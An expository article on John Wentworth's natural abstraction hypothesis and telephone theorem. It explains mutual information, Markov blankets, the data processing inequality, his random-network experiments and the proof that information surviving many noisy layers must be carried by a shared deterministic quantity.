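# Information at a distance and the telephone theorem: abstraction as what survives noisy transmission

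## Information, causal graphs and Markov blankets

Information at a distance is what an observer can learn about one part of a system from another part when many noisy variables lie in between. For example, someone with a good enough thermometer could estimate roughly how hot a toaster is from the air several metres away. They could hardly find out which of its wires glows brightest or where the crumbs lie, even though the air right beside the toaster depends a little on both. That detail is lost along the way, but some information about the overall temperature survives.

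John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), asked the question in this form, and the toaster example comes from his 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem*. He thinks the facts that survive the trip are mostly what people mean by abstractions. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explained on Daniel Filan's podcast in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), very different minds will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans already use, and they come mostly from information relevant at a distance. If he is right, people with the right mathematics should be able to look inside a neural network and find concepts they recognise. The hypothesis is largely an empirical matter, and his theorems bear only on the part about distance. They use a few standard ideas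 from probability and information theory.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

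Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once an observer knows Y. Someone rolls a fair die and tells a friend only whether the number is even. The friend began with log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits of uncertainty, and now has three equally likely numbers left, which is 1.585 bits. The report was worth exactly 1 bit.

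A particular observation can increase uncertainty about a variable, even though observations never do so on average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two fair bits U and Y, where X is 1 if either of them is 1. X is 1 with probability 3/4, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If Y is observed to be 0, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its entropy rises to 1 bit. If Y is 1, X must be 1 and its entropy falls to 0. The average over the two cases is half a bit, which is less than 0.811, so Y carries information about X.

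Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Relabelling the values of either variable one-to-one doesn't change it. So if the air at some spot were always cooler than the toaster by the same known amount, a thermometer there would be as informative as one on the toaster itself. Unpredictable differences in temperature, such as those caused by small air currents, destroy information.

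Two variables X and Z are conditionally independent given a third, Y, if an observer who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, that is, if I(X;Z|Y) = 0. For example, two thermometers in the same kitchen usually agree, so each reading gives information about the other. But if their errors are unrelated and someone already knows the true temperature, one reading doesn't help them guess the other.

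Learning a third variable can also create a dependence. If two fair coins are tossed independently, neither gives any information about the other. But once we know whether they match, either coin determines the other, and the mutual information between them rises from 0 to 1 bit. For the same reason, a variable's Markov blanket in a causal graph includes the other parents of its children.

### Causal graphs and Markov chains

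A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which. Formally, it is a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) defines a Bayesian network as a finite set of variables joined by arrows that never run in a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. A variable with no parents has a distribution of its own.

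The kitchen gives a graph with five variables. The dial setting influences the toaster's temperature. The toaster's temperature and a draught from the window both influence the temperature of the air beside the toaster, and that air influences the reading on a thermometer across the room:

dial → toaster → nearby air → reading, with draught → nearby air.

The probability of any complete state is then the product of the probabilities of the dial setting, the draught, the toaster's temperature given the dial, the nearby air given the toaster and draught, and the reading given the nearby air. Wentworth imagines a graph of this sort for the low-level physics of the whole universe. Nobody could write it down, but we know its general shape because physical things interact directly only with their neighbours in space and time.

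The simplest interesting graph is a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The dial, the toaster and the nearby air form such a chain. Once the toaster's actual temperature is known, the dial setting doesn't help predict the air temperature. The chain condition means that X and Z are conditionally independent given Y. This condition is symmetric in X and Z, so the chain also holds in reverse, and someone who knows the toaster's temperature learns nothing more about the dial by feeling the air. If turning the dial also switched on a fan, the graph would need an extra arrow from the dial to the air, and the three variables would no longer form a chain.

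### Posteriors and sufficient statistics

A posterior is the probability distribution over something unknown after an observation. For example, if a copier gets a fair bit (0 or 1) wrong 10% of the time, an observer who sees a copy reading 1 has a posterior of 90% for 1 and 10% for 0. In the telephone theorem, the unknown is an original message M_0, the observation is a much later version M_n, and the posterior is P(M_0 | M_n).

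A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps all the information relevant to a chosen target. If f(Y) is sufficient for X, then I(X;f(Y)) = I(X;Y), so discarding the rest of Y loses no information about X. Suppose the copier makes three separate copies of the same bit, with eight possible results from 000 to 111. Each copy that reads 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by nine, and each copy that reads 0 divides them by nine, so the order of the copies makes no difference.

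| Copies that read 1 | Results with that count | Posterior that the original was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 90% |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 10% |
| 0 | 000 | 0.1% |

The number of 1s is therefore a sufficient statistic for the original bit. It is also minimal, meaning it keeps nothing else. The full list of three copies is trivially sufficient, but it includes their order, which has no bearing on the original bit.

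The table also shows why the posterior always works as a sufficient statistic. Two observations that lead to the same posterior support the same predictions about the target, so anyone who cares only about the target has no reason to distinguish them. One reader made this point in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem* and called it tautological, which it is. But a posterior over a complicated M_0 can be huge. A count or a temperature that did the same job would be much more useful, and the same reader suspected that Wentworth was really looking for a statistic like that.

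### Two meanings of "Markov blanket"

Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. Textbooks define a Markov blanket of a variable as a set of other variables such that, given their values, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph. A variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form such a set.

For the toaster's temperature, the Markov blanket is the dial (a parent), the nearby air (a child) and the draught (the child's other parent). The draught belongs there even though it has no effect on the toaster, for the same reason that the note about the coins made them dependent. Once an observer knows the temperature of the air, the draught becomes evidence about the toaster. Lukewarm air beside the toaster suggests a cool toaster if the kitchen is still, and a hot one if a strong wind is blowing.

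Wentworth uses "Markov blanket" for something that looks quite different. He draws a line that cuts the causal graph into two pieces. The variables on one side are independent of the variables on the other, given the values of the edges (the arrows) that the line crosses. A reader of the 2021 post understandably could not reconcile this with the textbook definition. It is not obvious that an arrow has a value, and unlike a textbook blanket, the line does not belong to a particular variable. When the reader translated one definition into the other, the line also ended up in a different place on the drawing.

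Wentworth treats the graph as a system for passing messages. Each edge carries a message from parent to child, and the value of the edge is the parent's value. If a line cuts the graph in two, the cut edges carry everything that passes between the pieces, so an observer who knows their values can learn nothing more about one piece from the other.

Drawing the line around the variable *and its children* gives the textbook blanket again. In the kitchen, the line goes around the toaster and the nearby air. It crosses three arrows, whose messages are the dial setting (to the toaster), the draught (to the nearby air) and the temperature of the nearby air (to the reading). These are the three members of the textbook blanket. The children's other parents no longer need a special clause, because their arrows cross the line like any others.

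The reader also worked out a general translation, which Wentworth accepted as basically right. For any cut, the variables at the tails of the arrows it crosses form a textbook blanket between the remaining variables on either side. Any route from one side to the other must use a crossing arrow, and the observer already knows the variable at that arrow's tail. Knowing a variable can create a new dependence only when two arrows on the route both point into it, as toaster and draught both point into the nearby air. At the tail of a crossing arrow, at least one arrow on the route points out, so knowing that variable closes the route.

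Another commenter wondered whether the whole idea was empty, since one can draw a line anywhere and the definition then seems to mean only that the two sides are independent except in the ways that they aren't. Wentworth agreed that this was basically correct, but said the substance was in the claim that the list of crossing edges is complete. Calling something a Markov blanket between two parts of the world rules out every other channel between them. People can get that claim wrong, and in science they can test it by experiment. His example is a closed box. While it is shut, the inside can affect the outside only through the walls. The blanket consists of the walls together with the state of the contents at the moments of closing and opening, because influence also travels forward in time.

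Such cuts give "distance" its meaning here. In the interview with Filan, Wentworth described a small region of spacetime inside a sphere, that sphere inside a larger one, and so on. Each sphere is a Markov blanket, so information from the region can reach the third sphere only through the second, and the values on successive spheres form a Markov chain. Layers of air around a toaster would also work. Filan objected that the spheres can be close together or far apart, so counting them does not measure length, and Wentworth agreed. The construction defines what it means to keep moving further away, but not how far away anything is.

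### The data processing inequality

Once the layers form a Markov chain, an old theorem applies. The data processing inequality states that if X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

However Z is produced from Y, it cannot carry more information about X than Y does. The inequality can fail if Z also depends on X by a route that bypasses Y, which the chain condition rules out.

The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be added up in either order, starting with Y or starting with Z:

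I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left, I(X;Z|Y), is zero because X and Z are conditionally independent given Y in a Markov chain. This leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) can be at most I(X;Y).

A fair bit has 1 bit of entropy. If the copier has a 10% chance of flipping it, the uncertainty left about the original after one copy is the entropy of a 90/10 coin, 0.469 bits, so the copy keeps 0.531 bits. A copy of that copy, made with the same chance of a flip, differs from the original if exactly one of the two steps flipped the bit (two flips cancel out), which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The entropy of an 82/18 coin is 0.680 bits, so the second copy keeps 0.320 bits. The 0.211 bits lost between the first copy and the second are I(X;Y|Z), the information about the original that someone holding only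 the second copy would gain by looking at the first.

When the steps are unequal, a chain can keep less information than its noisiest step would alone. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.15*, a university problem, sets a flip chance of 10% in the first step and 20% in the second. For a fair bit, the first step alone would keep 0.531 bits and the second alone 0.278, but the two in a row keep only 0.173.

Strong data processing inequalities give tighter bounds for particular kinds of noise. If a copier flips a bit with probability δ, at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information about any earlier variable gets through, as Polyanskiy and Wu explain. With δ = 0.1 that is 64%, so the second copy could have kept at most 0.64 × 0.531 = 0.340 bits, and it kept 0.320. The same limit applies at every further copy, so the information falls toward zero as the chain gets longer.

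A second step doesn't have to lose information, however. If the second copier always flips the bit, its output is wrong whenever the first copy was right, but it still carries all 0.531 bits, since anyone who knows about the flip can undo it. The proof shows that I(X;Z) equals I(X;Y) exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is zero, meaning that someone who has Z would learn nothing more about X from Y.

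## 2020 to mid-2021: abstraction defined as the information that matters far away

Wentworth first defined abstraction in terms of distance in the spring of 2020, the year before the telephone theorem. He started from the looser idea that an abstract model, such as a street map, leaves out most of the detail of the thing it describes but still answers some questions correctly. This works as a definition only if the questions are chosen in advance. Otherwise anything counts as a map of anything, because someone can pick whichever questions it happens to answer correctly. So Wentworth required an abstraction to answer questions about things that are far away.

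### The definition

Take a low-level variable X, which can be a long list of numbers, such as every voltage in one part of a computer chip. Call the variables near it Z, and let Y be anything outside both. X and Y interact only through Z. The variables in Z are noisy, so they wipe out most of the detail in X before it reaches Y. A summary f(X) keeps everything that matters far away if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

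Someone who knows only the summary then makes the same predictions about distant things as someone who knows all of X. The definition allows the summary to be useless for predicting Z.

Wentworth's main example, from his 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is typing "4+3" into a computer. The processor goes through a complicated pattern of voltages and currents, but a person who wants to know what will appear on the screen thinks of this as adding two numbers. Here X is the voltages in the circuit that does the addition, Z is the circuitry around it, and Y is the screen. Wentworth says the exact voltages are irrelevant to anything more than a few microns away, where only the input and output numbers matter. Those numbers make up f(X).

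His other examples have summaries of different sizes. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can replace every other star with its total mass and the position of its centre of mass. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip knowing only their highway and approximate arrival time. Some statistical algorithms generate a long series of random samples, each slightly different from the last, and their users keep only samples that are far apart in the series. Those samples are roughly independent, so the summary contains almost no information.

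Whether a detail matters can depend on other details. Suppose a distant light is on exactly when two neighbouring bits differ. As with the two tossed coins, the second bit gives information about the light only to someone who knows the first. Wentworth averaged over everything nearby, so a summary of the second bit alone does not keep its value. But if X contains both bits, its summary has to record whether they differ. The summary therefore depends on how the world is divided into pieces.

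One reader asked in what sense a brick wall is noisier than air. The wall blocks the view, but "opaque" seems a better word for that than "noisy". The same reader noticed that the equation holds either way, because it depends only on what can be learned about Y from X, not on why the rest was lost.

Another reader was unsure how to treat abstractions that leak, and gave the example of "row hammer", a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Programmers normally ignore the electrical charges that store the bits, but row hammer makes those charges matter to the rest of the program. The 2020 definition requires the two probabilities to be equal, and here they are not, so the stored bits alone are not a complete summary. To be usable on real machines, the definition would need a limit on how much leakage is tolerable, which it lacks.

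Wentworth also wanted a version for planning, which requires predicting what would happen if someone changed X. A driver who must reach the highway by noon can choose the streets later, as long as every route that arrives by noon has the same effect on the rest of the trip. Many ordinary abstractions fail the strongest form of this requirement. For example, the equations of fluid flow would give wrong predictions if somebody pushed every molecule in a region into one corner. Wentworth suggested a weaker form, in which the person intervening sets only the summary and the details take typical values compatible with it.

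### Many variables at once

The definition so far covers one variable and everything far from it. Wentworth found it more useful to apply it to many variables in parallel, for example to every small block of circuitry on a chip. Take two blocks X₁ and X₂ that are far apart, with summaries S₁ = f₁(X₁) and S₂ = f₂(X₂). He showed that

P(X₁, X₂) = P(S₁, S₂) · P(X₁ | S₁) · P(X₂ | S₂).

This means the blocks are independent given their summaries. The summaries can still be strongly correlated, for example when one block sends a number to the other. But once the digital values are known, the precise voltages in one block give no information about the precise voltages in the other.

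The proof for two blocks is short. By the definition, S₁ can replace X₁ when predicting X₂, so P(X₁, X₂) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | S₁). Bayes' rule gives P(X₂ | S₁) = P(X₂) · P(S₁ | X₂) / P(S₁). Also by the definition, S₂ can replace X₂ when predicting S₁, so P(S₁ | X₂) = P(S₁ | S₂). Because each summary is a function of its block, P(X₁) = P(S₁) · P(X₁ | S₁) and P(X₂) = P(S₂) · P(X₂ | S₂). Substituting these and cancelling P(S₁) gives the formula.

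The same formula works for any number of blocks, provided no two are close together. The exact voltages of neighbouring blocks may well influence each other, and the formula doesn't apply to such pairs. Distant blocks resemble software components, which programmers try to write so that they interact only through a published interface.

 Shah did point it out in a comment, and added that abstractions in practice would have this property only approximately.

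### The best summary is a probability distribution

Many summaries satisfy the definition, including X itself, which keeps everything. The smallest is the posterior over the distant variables, P(Y | X). Wentworth proved this with his minimal map lemma, starting with a single yes-or-no question q and some data X. He showed that P(q | X) keeps all the information X has about q and nothing that any other complete summary could leave out.

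The three copies of a bit already illustrated the first half, that the posterior loses no information about q. In Wentworth's example, someone works late calculating the probability of q from a huge pile of data, then loses the data overnight. If they remember that the answer was 70%, they can still make the same prediction.

The second half uses the data processing inequality. Let g(X) be any other summary that loses no information about q. The inequality then holds with equality, which happens only if X gives no further information about q once g(X) is known. So P(q | X) = P(q | g(X)), and the posterior can be computed from g(X). *How to Throw Away Information* extends this result from one question to any question about Y by using a full probability distribution.

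The smallest summary can still take more bits to store than it provides about the variable being inferred. In the copier example, the posterior probability that the original bit was 1 is either 90% or 10% after one copy, each half the time. Storing which of the two it is takes 1 bit, but the copy provides only 0.531 bits about the original.

One reader objected that a posterior also contains the prior probability of q, which doesn't come from the data. Wentworth accepted this. The prior changes the posterior's value, but it doesn't change which observations lead to the same posterior, as long as it doesn't rule anything out. If the original bit in the copier example had only a 20% chance of being 1, two copies out of three reading 1 would give a posterior of 69% instead of 90%, but it still wouldn't matter which two.

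Physicists had used much the same construction for processes that unfold in time. In computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, two histories of a process belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. This is the minimal map with X as the past and Y as the whole future. For example, suppose that in a random sequence of 0s and 1s, a 1 is always followed by a 0, while the digit after a 0 is decided by a fair coin toss. The endlessly many possible histories fall into only two causal states, because only the last digit affects the probabilities of what follows.

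Causal states keep what is relevant to the very next moment, whereas Wentworth's definition ignores whatever is nearby. In the sequence above, the last digit changes the chance that the next one is a 1 by 50 percentage points. For the tenth digit after it, the difference is about 0.1 points. That is negligible in practice, but the 2020 equation is exact, so a summary for predicting the tenth digit still has to keep the last digit. The definition drops a detail like this completely only in the limit of infinite distance, which is the subject of the telephone theorem.

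### Who decides what is far away

In the 2020 post, the person using the definition chooses each variable's neighbours, and Wentworth wrote that the way to choose them may vary by application. The neighbours could be points close together in space or time, or come from Markov blankets in a causal graph. Different choices can produce different summaries of the same X.

The abstraction can also depend on direction. Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that nested blankets drawn along one beam would give a different abstraction from blankets drawn along the other, and that most directions would carry neither signal. He also mentioned versions without nested blankets, in which the episode is information shared by everything in a cone of air leading away from the house,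 much as all the parts of a gear share its rotation speed.

This might seem to make abstraction a matter of taste. Another reader worried similarly that a researcher who builds both a simulated world and the thing that perceives it could be putting human concepts in by hand. Wentworth replied that information at a distance is a property of the universe more than of the observer, like conservation of energy.

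Someone has to choose what to summarise and what counts as near it. After that, the physics alone determines which information gets far away, so two people who make the same choice must find the same summary. The definition leaves open whether different minds would make the same choice.

### The claim that summaries are small

The definition is mainly useful when f(X) is much simpler than X, and Wentworth thought it usually was. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) claimed that the physical world contains subsystems for which all the information relevant far away fits into a relatively low-dimensional summary, meaning one made up of a few numbers.

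A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. When balls bounce perfectly elastically in a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions and velocities grow with every collision until only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box are still predictable. Wentworth's most general argument came from science. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters who control about a dozen of them get the same speed every time.

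These examples make the claim plausible, but they are a biased sample, because people notice gears and gases partly for being easy to summarise. One reader of the project's announcement replied that the social sciences are a notable exception to the pattern, and doubted that there is one natural set of abstractions, since different cultures and academic fields come up with different ones. Wentworth planned to test the hypothesis by simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information reaches distant parts of it, and checking whether a few numbers could hold that information. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could list the abstractions in any environment.

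### Random networks

Calculating such a summary exactly is extremely hard in general, because it means averaging over every possible state of all the noisy variables in between. So Wentworth began with linear-Gaussian networks, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus random noise from a bell curve. Standard matrix operations can handle these networks, which are also a decent approximation of some physical systems, such as a solid object whose molecules pull on each other elastically while heat jostles them.

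He had tried a rougher version in April 2020, with 1,000 variables and random links between them. When the links were weak, the variables were nearly independent, but when they were stronger, a single shared component accounted for about 98.9% of the correlations among the 100 variables he looked at. The shift between the two was abrupt, like a phase transition.

Wentworth's 2021 experiment, described in *Background*, used 50,000 variables. He placed them as points on a plane and joined neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs of variables were many steps apart, like most things in physical space. He drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. This put the network at the boundary between the two patterns he had seen before, one in which noise wipes out everything and one in which a single component dominates. Both patterns have very simple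 summaries, so the boundary seemed the hardest test.

He then picked three patches of roughly 110 variables each, far apart from one another, and calculated the covariance (how far two variables vary together) between every variable in one patch and every variable in another. In a Gaussian system, the rank of this table of covariances equals the number of independent weighted sums of one patch's variables that help to predict the other patch. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the table. So if only three singular values are nonzero, three numbers summarise everything in one patch that helps to predict the other.

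| Singular value | Patches 1 and 2 | Share of the largest | Patches 1 and 3 | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 599,000 | 1 | 750 billion | 1 |
| 2nd | 122 | 0.0002 | 59 billion | 0.08 |
| 3rd | 0.19 | 0.0000003 | 251 million | 0.0003 |
| 4th | 0.001 | 0.000000002 | 2,239 | 0.000000003 |

Computers store numbers to about sixteen digits, and Wentworth usually trusted only about half of them after a calculation like this, so he treated the fourth value and everything below it as probably rounding error. At most seven values were nonzero for the first pair and eight for the second, but he thought the real number was closer to three for both.

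He also checked whether patch 1 had the same summary from both vantage points. Two of its three summary variables matched, with correlations of about 0.996. This was the more interesting result for his hypothesis, because a concept is much more useful if it helps predict many different distant things. Other runs gave summaries of two to five variables, and the number that matched varied. The method failed mostly when the patches overlapped or were very close together.

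A patch's boundary always works as a summary, because it is a Markov blanket. Wentworth checked that he hadn't just rediscovered this by making one patch larger and larger. The number of variables on its boundary grew, while the number in his summary stayed constant.

The results are good evidence that far-away information has very few dimensions in networks of this type, but weaker evidence that it has exactly three. For the second pair of patches, there is a clear break after the third singular value, with the fourth about 100,000 times smaller. For the first pair, the values drop more evenly, by successive factors of about 4,900, 630 and 190, and the count of three comes mainly from where Wentworth stopped trusting the arithmetic. With random weights there is no reason for the fourth value to be exactly zero, so the experiment measured how quickly the values shrink.

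The layout of the network also mattered. Wentworth repeated the experiment on networks with links between random pairs of variables, where any two variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries then needed 10 to 12 dimensions, and they matched from different vantage points only some of the time. He thought such networks were poor models of the physical world and was surprised that they worked as well as they did. He also argued, but didn't prove, that a network which abstracts well at the boundary should abstract well everywhere.

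Slides from the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* give the same singular values for the first pair of patches. Their conclusion is that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This claim is more modest than the one Wentworth had announced for most physical systems, because it allows someone to search for a convenient way to divide up the world. Neither claim had a proof, and in 2023 he conceded that he had been too confident about low dimension.

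### Why the linear approach failed

Wentworth gave himself six months for the project. He planned to extend the method from linear systems to more realistic ones by treating each small region as approximately linear, and to learn from experiments run in quick succession. He soon ran into chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until they affect everything. For example, uncertainty about how butterflies flap their wings eventually ruins a forecast of a hurricane's path. Wentworth believed chaos was a major reason most information fails to travel far, so his method had to work for chaotic systems.

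He had hoped to work out which information would be lost by measuring how fast nearby states move apart in each small region, but these local measurements aren't enough. Suppose a point moves along an infinite line and its position doubles at every step. After ten steps, a rough measurement of its position gives a very precise estimate of where it started, because any measurement error shrinks by a factor of 1,024 when traced back to the start. If the point instead moves around a circle one metre in circumference, with its distance from a fixed mark doubling at every step and wrapping around, the same measurement after ten steps leaves 1,024 possible starting places. These are spread evenly around the circle, so the measurement gives no idea of which part of the circle the point came from.

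Over a few millimetres, the line and the circle both appear only to stretch by a factor of two. The information disappears because the path folds back on itself, which is visible only on a large scale. Wentworth concluded that the linear approach was a "nonstarter" for calculating what chaos wipes out.

A reader later replied that Wentworth had given up too much, since plenty of useful systems aren't chaotic and many fall between simple linear networks and chaos. He answered that the attempt predated the telephone theorem, which covers chaotic systems and many others.

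Without linear approximations, Wentworth also needed a new way to write summaries down. By the lemma, the best summary is a probability distribution, but for most objects that distribution is impossibly large. Describing how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another would require a probability for every combination of their states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of patches. People's brains handle chairs with far less storage, so he assumed that a more compact form existed. He looked for it in statistical mechanics, where physicists already describe chaotic systems with a few conserved quantities such as energy.

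## The telephone theorem of 2021 and its proof

Wentworth's telephone theorem, published in 2021, greatly narrowed his idea of what a long-distance summary can look like. According to the theorem, information gets through an unlimited number of noisy layers only if each late layer shares some quantity with the next, either exactly or with a difference that shrinks to zero. This makes summaries easier to look for, because comparing adjacent layers takes far less computation than working out how everything in one place depends on everything far away.

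### The party game and its layers

The theorem is named after the party game telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and the last one announces what they heard. Wentworth noticed that the contents usually end up scrambled, but the length of the message often comes through fairly well.

In a very small version of the game, the message is "fish", "dish", "cat" or "hat", each equally likely, so it has 2 bits of entropy. At each whisper, the listener has a 10% chance of mishearing the first letter, which swaps "fish" with "dish" or "cat" with "hat", but always gets the number of letters right. M_0 is the original word and M_n is the word after n whispers. The first letter behaves just like the bit in the copier with a 10% error rate, and the length adds 1 bit that never changes.

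| Whispers | Chance that the first letter is still right | Information about the original word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.531 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 1.320 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 1.079 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 1.008 bits |
| 20 | 50.6% | 1.0001 bits |

Wentworth modelled the whole world as a game like this. The messages are nested Markov blankets, such as the layers of air around the toaster, with the toaster's temperature as M_0. Each M_n includes whatever crosses its layer, in either direction and at any time. The layers therefore form a Markov chain, and the proof uses no other fact about the physics. The arrows in the graph need not represent causes, as long as the probabilities factorise according to the graph.

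One reader objected that people often recover lost information. A listener who missed a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, even a week later, and someone who forgets an insight may have it again and put it in a book. But in these cases the layer includes more than the whispers. If the listener can still ask, the speaker's memory also carries information from the past to the future, so the Markov blanket has to include that memory, and the word was still in the layer.

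### Why late layers lose almost nothing

The first half of the argument is about amounts of information. By the data processing inequality, M_{n+1} never carries more information about M_0 than M_n does:

I(M_0;M_1) ≥ I(M_0;M_2) ≥ I(M_0;M_3) ≥ …

Mutual information is also never negative. A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero must approach some limit, here I_∞. Once the sequence is very close to I_∞, it can fall only slightly further, so every later step must conserve the information almost perfectly.

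The losses at all the steps add up to I(M_0;M_1) − I_∞, which is at most I(M_0;M_1). So if M_1 carries 10 bits about M_0, at most 1,000 later steps can lose 0.01 bits or more. The bound doesn't limit where these steps occur, so they could all come at the beginning, or some could be a million layers out.

Wentworth noted that the argument assumes M_1 carries a finite amount of information about M_0. That could fail if M_0 were a temperature with infinitely many decimal places and M_1 were an exact copy of it. A little Gaussian noise in the first layer makes the amount finite, as long as the temperature has finite variance.

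The limit can be zero, as it is for a bit that passes through the noisy copier repeatedly. In the four-word game it is 1 bit. Wentworth called long-range information "roughly binary". After one whisper, a player can be 90% sure of the first letter, but after twenty, players still know the length for certain and practically nothing about the first letter.

He also thought this explained why people tend to picture information as a substance that is either present or absent, for example when they draw the information in several variables as overlapping circles. That picture fails for the two coins and the fact of whether they match, because the region where all three circles overlap must have negative size. Wentworth suggested that the picture works better for information at a distance, but this doesn't quite follow, since players could pass on all three facts perfectly and the overlap would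 still be negative. A reader who had written a paper on such diagrams defended them, saying that the circles obey consistent rules for any number of variables if one accepts negative regions, although nobody has a good interpretation of those regions.

### When two layers carry the same information

The second half of the argument asks what it takes for a step to lose nothing at all. Wentworth's answer was that M_n and M_{n+1} carry the same amount of information about M_0 exactly when there are functions f_n and f_{n+1} that meet two conditions:

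1. f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1.
2. P(M_0 | M_n) = P(M_0 | f_n(M_n)), and the same holds for n+1.

The first condition is the deterministic constraint. The second means that the shared quantity contains all the information either layer has about M_0. In the party game, players can perfectly conserve information about the message's length only if each message is always exactly as long as the one before.

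The two functions don't have to be the same. If each layer of air were exactly 2 degrees cooler than the layer inside it, f_n could be the temperature of layer n plus 2n degrees, which gives the toaster's temperature at every layer. Applying the same one-to-one change to both functions, such as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit, is also harmless.

Wentworth proved the claim in an appendix to his post. Leon Lang later wrote out every step for variables with finitely many values, in a note called *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. The proof begins by supposing that the two layers carry equal information about M_0. The derivation of the data processing inequality gave

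I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}) + I(M_0;M_n | M_{n+1}).

If the first two terms are equal, the third is zero. So M_0 and M_n are independent given M_{n+1}, and the variables form a Markov chain in the order M_0 → M_{n+1} → M_n as well as the original order, M_0 → M_n → M_{n+1}.

Now take particular values m_0, m_n and m_{n+1}, and write their joint probability along each of the two chains:

P(m_0 | m_n) · P(m_n, m_{n+1}) = P(m_0, m_n, m_{n+1}) = P(m_0 | m_{n+1}) · P(m_n, m_{n+1}).

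Whenever m_n and m_{n+1} can occur together, P(m_n, m_{n+1}) is positive and we can divide by it. This leaves P(m_0 | m_n) = P(m_0 | m_{n+1}) for every m_0, so both layers give the same posterior over m_0.

This suggests using the posterior as the function. Let f_n(m_n) be the whole distribution P(M_0 | M_n = m_n), and define f_{n+1} in the same way. The two functions are equal for every pair of values (m_n, m_{n+1}) that can occur together. These pairs have total probability 1, so f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1, which is the first condition.

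The second condition holds because a posterior is always a sufficient statistic. An observer who knows only that the posterior is some distribution p must average over every value of M_n that leads to p, and the average of identical posteriors is p again. For example, if the first whisper garbled the first letter completely, hearing "fish" and hearing "dish" would both lead to a posterior of half "fish" and half "dish". A player who knew only that posterior would know as much about the original word as a player who heard the whisper.

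The converse takes one line. If functions satisfying both conditions exist, then

I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;f_n(M_n)) = I(M_0;f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}).

The two outer equalities come from the second condition and the middle one from the first. In the note, Lang expresses slight doubt about the middle step because f_n(M_n) and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) are only "almost" the same random variable. The step is valid because the two variables differ only in outcomes with a total probability of zero, which contribute nothing to the sums that define mutual information.

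### The double Markov lemma and common information

Information theorists already knew this half of the theorem as the double Markov lemma. *Double Markovity for quantum systems* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) states it for three variables, A, B and C, and refers to an exercise in a textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner. If A → B → C and A → C → B are both Markov chains, there are functions g_1 and g_2 such that g_1(B) = g_2(C) with probability 1, and A is independent of B and C given this shared value. Replacing A with M_0, B with M_n and C with M_{n+1} gives Wentworth's result. The proof is also essentially the same. It groups the values of B that lead to the same distribution over A, and does the same for C.

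Researchers mainly use the lemma to show that Gaussian distributions are optimal for certain problems in information theory. Hayashi and Zhao extended it to quantum systems, where measurements can interfere with one another and it wasn't obvious that two systems would have a common function. They showed that the two systems still share a label, which is a classical variable.

The deterministic constraint also resembles the common information that Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in the 1970s, which is the entropy of the most detailed quantity that an observer could calculate with certainty from either of two variables alone. Drawing a line between each value of M_n and each value of M_{n+1} that can occur with it sorts the values into connected groups, and the most detailed shared quantity is the name of the group. In the four-word game, "fish" and "dish" form one group and "cat" and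 "hat" the other, so the common information between neighbouring layers is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1.531 bits, because hearing "fish" also makes "fish" the most likely next word. The extra half a bit doesn't count as common information because the next word is only likely to be "fish", not certain to be.

If f_n and f_{n+1} are equal with certainty, they can depend only on the group. So the common information between two layers is an upper limit on how much information about M_0, or about anything else, they can conserve perfectly.

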